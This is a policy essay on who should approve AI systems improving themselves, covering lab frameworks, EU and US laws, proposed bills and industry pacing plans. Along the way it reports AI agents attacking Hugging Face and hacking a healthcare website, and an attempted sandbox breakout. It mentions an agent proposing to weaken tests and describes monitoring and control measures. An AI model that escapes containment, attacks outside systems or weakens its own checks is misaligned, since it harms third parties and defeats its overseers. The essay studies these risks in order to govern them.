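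In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a different complaint. They examined earlier proposals for AI safety cases and concluded that these had taken the name from engineering but left out much of the method. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. Most of the AI proposals relied on finding no problem with a finished model. One published template put test results directly under a claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two.

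Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision someone has already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, thinks developers should collect evidence instead of writing safety cases, because writing them makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a project.

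OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism. They require an argument before training begins and make named managers responsible for it. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not earlier training or later use. Feakins and colleagues had objected to dividing a safety case by stages because the stages affect one another. The reviewers' careers also depend on successful models. Putting safety into their performance reviews helps, though those reviews presumably cover progress as well. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the field "miles ahead" of where it stood, which seems about right.

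### Three stages and their reviewers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work), and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's alignment. It therefore trains frontier models with no live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using the model, it may reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. It has built a "control room" that can stop a research workload from producing more output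 within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

When OpenAI moves a model into internal use, the model can start work on its successor. At that point, the company gives up some of its physical barriers and relies more on the property it finds hardest to verify. It has to make this trade if it wants the work done, which is a good reason to look closely at who approves it.

The main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, it receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends deployment, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI promises the committee regular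 contact with the safety teams and the full board periodic briefings.

The executives who run the business make the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The September guidelines are stricter as written, since any one of several managers could stop a training run. In the looser November document, OpenAI writes that its determinations at each stage "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body. Employees can at least request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

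*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body somewhat independent of management that is meant to hold the company to its public mission. At Google DeepMind, once a model set off an early-warning test, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council had to approve the response.

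### One model through the gates

Suppose a developer that follows OpenAI's published rules wants to train a new coding model that it hopes will help build the next one. The table combines the 2025 framework with the guidelines and practices of late 2026.

| Gate | Evidence needed | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the training run | A safety case: training does not reward tampering, the sandbox has withstood attack, and the model's awareness of tests is below the blocking level | Head of research or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist; each can veto |
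| Continuing the run | Staff have explained each serious alert in time | On-call staff; the run pauses if nobody responds |
| Internal use | Tests against the High and Critical thresholds, alignment results, and a report on safeguards | A safety review, possibly with the Safety Advisory Group; leadership decides |
| Release | The same, with evidence that outsiders can't easily misuse the model | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides; the board committee oversees |
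| Letting the model run experiments without approval | Not specified | Not specified |

The head of safety sends the case back once because the sandbox tests used an older, weaker model. The three managers then approve the run. In the third week, a monitor flags an attempt to reach a server outside the sandbox. The engineer on call can't explain it within half an hour, so she pauses the run. The cause turns out to be a faulty software package, and training resumes the next day.

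The finished model is about as useful as a good mid-career engineer. That puts it at High for self-improvement, and the company tightens its security. The model is far below Critical, and leadership approves internal use. Within a month, the model is proposing experiments and running them after a researcher approves each one.

Three months later the researchers notice that they have approved 99% of the model's proposals, and they stop checking them in advance. The model hasn't changed, so it crosses no capability threshold, and nobody is starting a training run or releasing anything. Yet the researchers have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, possibly without anyone signing off on the change.

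OpenAI's framework might cover the change, because it applies to any "significant change in the deployment conditions" of a model that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. But OpenAI's examples are changes such as letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a research team that stops reading proposals may not think it is changing deployment conditions. A developer could close this gap by requiring a separate safety case, with its own signatory, before each reduction in human approval. This is consistent with the stepwise view, which arguably requires it.

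Few people who hold this view want developers alone to approve each increase in autonomy. Pachocki would turn the companies' voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. The criteria for the first limit would centre on whether people can still monitor what the model does.

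Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. They think society should decide how far to let such a system go, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

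## The case for making the decision a matter of public law

Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far to let AI develop beyond human understanding. Supporters of a law take this idea further than most developers do. They argue that if AI research without human supervision could harm everyone, a company shouldn't have the authority to permit it, however careful its internal reviews are. They want public bodies that answer to the people at risk to have that authority.

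### Who bears the risk

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a few senior managers can approve or veto a training run. They answer to the company's leadership, which answers to its board and investors. Outsiders have no say, although an accident can affect them. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government healthcare website in 2026, and that the company was slow to notify those affected by its breaches.

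Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said that protection from rogue AI could not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires in California". He proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement and an agency that could inspect laboratories and order them to pause or shut down.

Dario Amodei argues for legal rules by comparing AI with aviation and medicines, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report. Even if most companies work safely, one that doesn't can put the public at risk. Voluntary promises don't address this risk, because that company is the least likely to make or keep them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks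 wrong.

Under this argument, the decision belongs to elected government, which might well allow AI systems to improve themselves without human supervision. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. President Trump has the kind of electoral mandate that Altman lacks, so supporters of public authority can't just dismiss his decision. They can say that Congress should settle the matter openly, and that voters can later reverse a bad law. But voters can't reverse a loss of control, so many supporters of public law also want the law to be cautious.

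National legislatures, like AI companies, don't answer to everyone at risk. The Australians whose healthcare website OpenAI's agents hacked can't vote for members of Congress. If the objection to letting companies decide is that the people at risk have no say, it also applies, though less strongly, to letting the United States decide alone.

It is harder to know what the public wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll, apparently the same one, in which 56% called the two a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined AI and data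 centres in one question, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity and land rather than who supervises AI research.

In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for much the same position, and the question was about how capable AI should become, not whether it should improve itself or who should give permission. These results show public support for caution, but they are weak evidence for any particular way of making the decision.

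### Where existing law begins

Product laws usually apply once a product reaches customers, but a developer can put a model to work on its successor long before then. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary. METR found in early 2026 that developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. A law that applies only from release would therefore not cover the developer's decision to adopt a model for its own research.

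People disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers that decision. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. It applies to a company that puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". The Act would therefore seem to cover a research agent that a developer provides to staff in its Paris office.

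It is less clear whether the Act covers general-purpose models before release, because for these it refers only to placing a model "on the market", which sounds like release. Pistillo finds an answer in Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market. A model can't do much AI research without access to code and computers, so nearly any model that a developer uses for this work would be part of a system.

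The same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore argue that its research is exempt. This argument becomes less believable as AI does more of the work. Anthropic, for example, now relies on Claude for most of its code and could not easily tell a regulator that this work is inessential to its products.

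The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and work on a model before the company puts it into service or on the market. Pistillo reads both exemptions narrowly. He considers building the next commercial model to be product research rather than science, and he thinks the second exemption ends once the company starts using the model. On this reading, the Act would not cover most experiments but would apply when a developer uses a finished model to work on its successor. He concedes that the line between science and product research is blurry. For example, a company might base its next product on a new way of learning that a model devised for a scientific paper.

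The Act may also miss research done outside the Union. Suppose an American company runs an unreleased model only in California and uses it to design the next one. If it sends the model's findings to researchers in Paris for use there, the Act might apply, because it covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the Union. If the findings stay in California, the Act probably wouldn't apply to the work until the company brought a model to Europe. A developer that wanted to avoid the rule could keep its European staff away from its most sensitive research.

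The Act's voluntary Code of Practice is more explicit. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. Signatories must also tell regulators, in their reports, how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator could learn a good deal about self-improvement from these reports. But the company still judges whether its own risks are acceptable, and these duties apply only to models that the Act covers, so the Code can't settle the dispute about internal use.

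California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. They must publish a framework explaining how they do so, and then follow it. But they don't need the state's approval for the framework or its permission to use a model.

OpenAI's account of how it complies shows how much a company can decide for itself. Its governance framework covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That seems narrower than the duty in the California law, which concerns catastrophic risk from internal use in general. OpenAI says a model may go on to further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company decides this itself, considering advice from its own advisory group and, where available, outside experts.

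New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, so it probably applies to internal use in much the same way.

| Law | Does it reach a decision before release? | Main duty | Enforcement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed for internal use | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission's AI Office; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
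| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for models the Act covers | Continue development or use only if the signatory finds the risk acceptable | No penalty of its own; signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for internal use | Publish and follow a framework that covers risks from internal use | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
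| New York RAISE Act | Probably, for internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

No law in the table requires a developer to get permission before training a model or letting it build another, so the decision stays with the developer. The laws do require the developer to think about the risk, write down its method and report failures. This is useful because a regulator or a court can later compare what the developer did with what it promised.

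The American penalties are also small. California's law applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A European fine could hurt a developer, but only if the Act applies to the conduct.

### What Washington has offered

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It might still improve how a company runs its reviews, but a signatory could give its models more autonomy, or leave the accord, without breaking any law.

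Some of the same companies have asked for more. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Amodei went further on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation and warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks of training, internal use and release, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could halt the training or use of a highly capable model that failed to meet safety standards.

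His remaining principle applies directly to self-improvement. After training an advanced model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A chain of self-improvement could therefore complete at most about six rounds a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, compared with thirteen at the four-week pace in OpenAI's example of critical self-improvement. The proposal covers the decision that existing laws leave to the company, but it would only delay the model's use and would not require anyone's approval after the wait.

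The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get government approval to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Ro Khanna's planned bill would have an agency license both training and deployment. Stan reports that the bill's conditional ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

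Khanna said he had consulted AI safety nonprofits, including METR and MIRI, rather than working from what executives asked for. That addresses a common suspicion that companies asking for regulation want rules they can easily meet and their smaller rivals can't. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still be good. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside his own company. Casar responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as Common Dreams reported.

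Less drastic bills would require developers to adopt a risk management framework. Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan support for this approach. Mark Warner and two other Democratic senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the midterms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. They will also be well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto. A law on self-improving AI would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), wants a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. Lau and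 colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and think the states may move faster than Congress. State law could fill some of the gap, as California's already has, but a developer may be able to move sensitive work to another state more easily than to another country.

### A licence for each degree of independence

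A licence need not cover all AI development. In July 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Economic Observer* published an essay proposing a five-level scheme in which controls tighten as AI takes over more of the research. Huxiu's republished version, *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), summarises the levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
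| 2 | Improves a design automatically towards a fixed goal | An isolated environment and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on its access to resources; compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous auditing |
| 5 | Completes the whole cycle of self-improvement | In principle, no unsupervised development; the strictest security and a joint international assessment for every experiment |

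The essay criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for starting from how capable or dangerous a model is. It proposes four "gates" to control the separate steps of the cycle instead. A capability gate limits a system's freedom to modify itself and do original research, and a resource gate controls its access to important resources. An evaluation gate separates the stages of the work so that one system can't complete the cycle alone. A deployment gate requires people to approve every major change.

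This would catch some changes that a capability threshold misses. When the researchers in the earlier example stopped checking a model's proposals, the model became more independent though its abilities stayed the same. A regulator using these levels would have a reason to reassess the model.

Under the evaluation gate, the agent that proposed weakening the coding model's tests could not have approved its own proposal. But a developer might let a second AI model make the decision, and that model could share the first one's blind spots. The gate would protect much better if the rules also required approval from a person, or at least from a system with a different training history.

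Today's companies are hard to place on the scale. Anthropic's agents formed hypotheses and ran their own experiments in April 2026, which looks like level 3. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and doing large parts of more than 90% of it. Whether Anthropic needed a licence would depend on which figure a regulator used for "most of the research process".

The essay adds supporting duties, including logs that nobody can alter, quick reporting of anomalies, real access to models for outside bodies, and liability insurance that rises with the level. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to examine a developer's safeguards, but it would do little about the worst cases, because no insurer could pay for a permanent loss of human control.

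### A person who answers for the system

The National Law Review proposes borrowing from financial regulation. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients and for themselves, must supervise the automated systems they use and name the people responsible for doing so. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software.

An AI developer would likewise name a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous system. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system, when a problem goes to a human reviewer and who that reviewer is. The duties would grow with the system's independence, and a model would need documented human approval before it could modify itself or build its successor.

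If the researchers in the earlier example had worked under such a rule, someone would have had to sign the decision to stop checking proposals in advance. That person might still have signed, since 99% of the proposals had been acceptable. But they would have had a personal reason to ask about the other 1%, and a later investigator would have known whom to question.

OpenAI's guidelines already make named managers responsible for certain training runs, so the proposal is a smaller change than it might seem. The main difference is that a public regulator, rather than an employer, could punish a manager who failed. This approach has helped financial markets absorb new technology for decades, as National Law Review says, although it didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Courts can usually order compensation for a trading loss, but they may not be able to remedy the harm from an AI accident.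 The threat of punishment therefore has to make supervisors careful beforehand, because punishing them afterward can't undo an irreversible accident.

### Auditors whom the law requires

A supervisor inside the company can still share the company's interest in moving quickly, so many proposals add outside supervisors. Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and have them report directly to the new agency. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compares this arrangement to bank supervision.

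An auditor's influence depends on who receives the report and what they can do about it. If the report goes only to the company's board, the auditor is in much the same position as an internal safety team. If it goes to a regulator that cannot halt a project, the main sanction is publicity. Khanna's plan ties the audit to a licence, so a bad report could in principle stop the work.

California legislators have considered two narrower versions. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405, from the same year, would have made AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct. The bills might have helped to create the trustworthy auditing profession that a compulsory scheme would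 need, but in those versions neither would have required a developer to have an audit before training a model or using it internally.

### Whether regulators could keep up

The main practical objection to making the decision a matter of public law is that AI changes faster than regulators can, and that most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, the head of the new department would adjust the computing threshold only once a year. At the rate of progress that MIRI's drafters cite, by the first adjustment developers could match a model at the threshold using a third as much computing.

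Advocates reply that a regulator doesn't need to know everything a developer knows. National Law Review suggests that the law should name conduct that must not happen, such as a system escaping its permitted environment, entering other systems without authorisation or misleading the people who oversee it. Each company would have to show how its controls prevent such conduct, and strengthen them as its models improve. This way, the regulator would not have to rewrite its technical rules for every new kind of model. Amodei's licensed testing bodies would also let a government draw on experts it doesn't employ.

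This is a good answer for ordinary failures, but a weaker one for deciding whether to allow something new, because someone still has to judge whether the company's controls are good enough. An official who can't tell a sound safety case from a poor one may approve both. Rules against bad conduct also tend to take effect only after it has occurred. The *Economic Observer* essay compares the usual approach to AI safety with raising a dam a little whenever the water rises, which works only if the water rises slowly. It warns that self-improving AI could bring a sudden flood, and that automation would leave people less able to see it coming.

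The proposals differ considerably in how much expertise they take to enforce. An inspector enforcing a waiting period mainly has to establish when a model finished training and what the company has used it for since. A rule that a company must name a supervisor is even easier to check. Deciding whether a developer has reached level 4, or whether its agents may go on to level 5, would require people who understand the research almost as well as the developer does. Governments could start with the simpler rules while they hire those people, though they couldn't determine whether a particular model was safe by enforcing those rules.

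The effect of a slow regulator also depends on whether developers can proceed while it decides. California's law lets them proceed, whereas a licensing system would make them wait. A slow or understaffed licensing agency would therefore delay useful research, but it would not let a dangerous project through merely by failing to act. Opponents of licensing see that delay as a serious drawback. Supporters accept it because they think a postponed discovery is easier to make up for than a loss of control.

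## The case for slowing down together

A licensing system would slow AI development as a side effect, but some of the people who run the leading companies now want to slow it on purpose. They think models are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, though not that the work is too dangerous to do at all. They also expect rivals to overtake any company that slows down alone, so they want the leading developers to slow down together, on agreed conditions.

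### Why the pace matters

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own next generation. This and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him of the need to slow down. He worries that within six to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others may find this personal forecast extreme, but the argument for slowing down requires only the weaker claim that capabilities are improving faster than safeguards.

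In June 2026, Anthropic considered a pause by one company and concluded that it would change who was in front but achieve little else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six months to a year. If a company with a three-month lead stopped for six months while its rivals kept going, it would restart three months behind. If it was also the most careful company, the world might be less safe.

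The same arithmetic limits what American companies can do together, since a year's halt could use up their whole lead over China.

### What they propose

In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. It expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify that the others had. Nobody has built the systems to verify this, so the offer doesn't yet oblige Anthropic to stop anything, but the company promised to research them. It also said a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates.

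"Pacing" soon became the usual word for this idea. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei linked to its website when he used the phrase in September. By then he was asking for more than an option. Companies, he wrote, must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though they need not stop training them. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, the kind of access that an employee has.
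2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In the same month, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as senior people at two rival companies, Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

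Pachocki tried to make the idea more specific on 22 November, when he called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities. They suggested measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

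Developers can calculate perplexity while a model is training, so a limit based on it could take effect early. But the result depends on the text they use, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ in how well they use tools or carry out long research tasks. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it, probably for these reasons.

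The proposals give different answers to Anthropic's three questions. The table includes two steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

| Proposal or step | What triggers the delay | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional offer, June | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Amodei's essay, September | Nothing further; companies should slow down now | Companies have had adequate time to make their models safe | The companies, with outside evaluators to confirm it |
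| OpenAI's shared limits, November | A model is about to pass an agreed threshold | The developer demonstrates adequate safeguards | Not settled |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | A company finishes training an advanced model | 60 to 90 days pass | Congress sets the period; a qualified agency can extend it |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic |
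| Anthropic's training delay | The company wants better security and alignment before its next model | January 2027, if Anthropic is satisfied | Anthropic |

The waiting periods are the easiest to apply because they end on a set date, but that date could come before anyone has understood the model. OpenAI's limits avoid that problem, but someone must judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI hasn't said who.

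The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the case for building an option to pace. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and warned that a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. It still favoured some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. This supports the June position better than the September one, since a government can prepare for a slowdown without deciding that it needs one.

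Amodei's position on a full pause is unclear. In November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company had said in June that it would expect to join a verified pause. If China joined, his worry about authoritarian states developing advanced AI first would no longer apply, but he might still oppose a pause because he believes that companies can build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he differs from supporters of prohibition mainly over the feasibility of such an agreement or over the danger itself.

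### Who has agreed to what

Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had already told staff at a meeting that a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, was possible. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September. It later argued for common standards because of the "real competitive cost", and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI will publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, even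 though this information is commercially sensitive. Altman describes the proposed limits as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right", did not commit him to any particular policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model might prevent criminals from misusing it, but it would not slow self-improvement, because an unreleased model can still build its successor.

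Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google has nevertheless kept releasing models quickly. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

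Anthropic has gone furthest in slowing its own work. It now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei said the wait might get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait gives staff some time to inspect a model, but on its own it would do little to slow self-improvement, since it would still permit about 26 rounds a year, twice the pace in OpenAI's example of critical self-improvement.

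The six-week training delay is a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. I think he is right, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

The plan needs help from the US and Chinese governments, and neither has welcomed it. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

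### What the time is for

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deceptive or dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

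He would spend the time on alignment, testing, operational excellence, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Operational excellence presumably includes avoiding ordinary mistakes such as a badly configured test environment.

Anthropic's delay is a practical example. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' capabilities to security, monitoring, safeguards and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters so that the models are harder to steal. It has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is gradually replacing outside software with its own.

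These facts show that Anthropic is using the time, but not how much safer its next model will be. The number of vulnerabilities means little unless we know how serious they were and how many remain. Security is also easier to measure than alignment. A better test would compare results before and after the delay. Suppose engineers secretly trained 100 small models to tamper with their tests, and the company's monitors caught 60 of them in November. If the monitors caught 95 out of 100 new models in January, the company would have learned something useful, though a more capable model might still hide its tampering better.

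Pachocki's proposal comes closest to this, because developers would agree beforehand on the improvement they needed. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a fixed date, but the company would be judging its own work while an expensive training run waits.

Research also continues during the delay. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't stopped smaller experiments and that these will recover some of the lost time. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's drafters cite, six weeks of progress in methods would cut the computing needed for a given result by about 12%. A slowdown that covers only the largest training runs therefore delays progress by less than its full length.

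### Are the companies slowing down?

The obvious complaint is that the people calling for a slowdown are still speeding up. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing advanced models after September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering.

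The companies reply that they promised to slow down, not to stop. Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Releases are a poor measure of whether self-improvement is slowing. Better measures would be the time between large training runs and how soon each new model starts work on the next. By those measures, Anthropic has made a small but real sacrifice.

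Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, thinks even the legal waiting periods that Amodei proposes are "too fast". He said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he pointed out that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his legislative principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

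### Who would gain

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* observes that Anthropic is asking for a way to slow a race in which it is a front-runner. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it.

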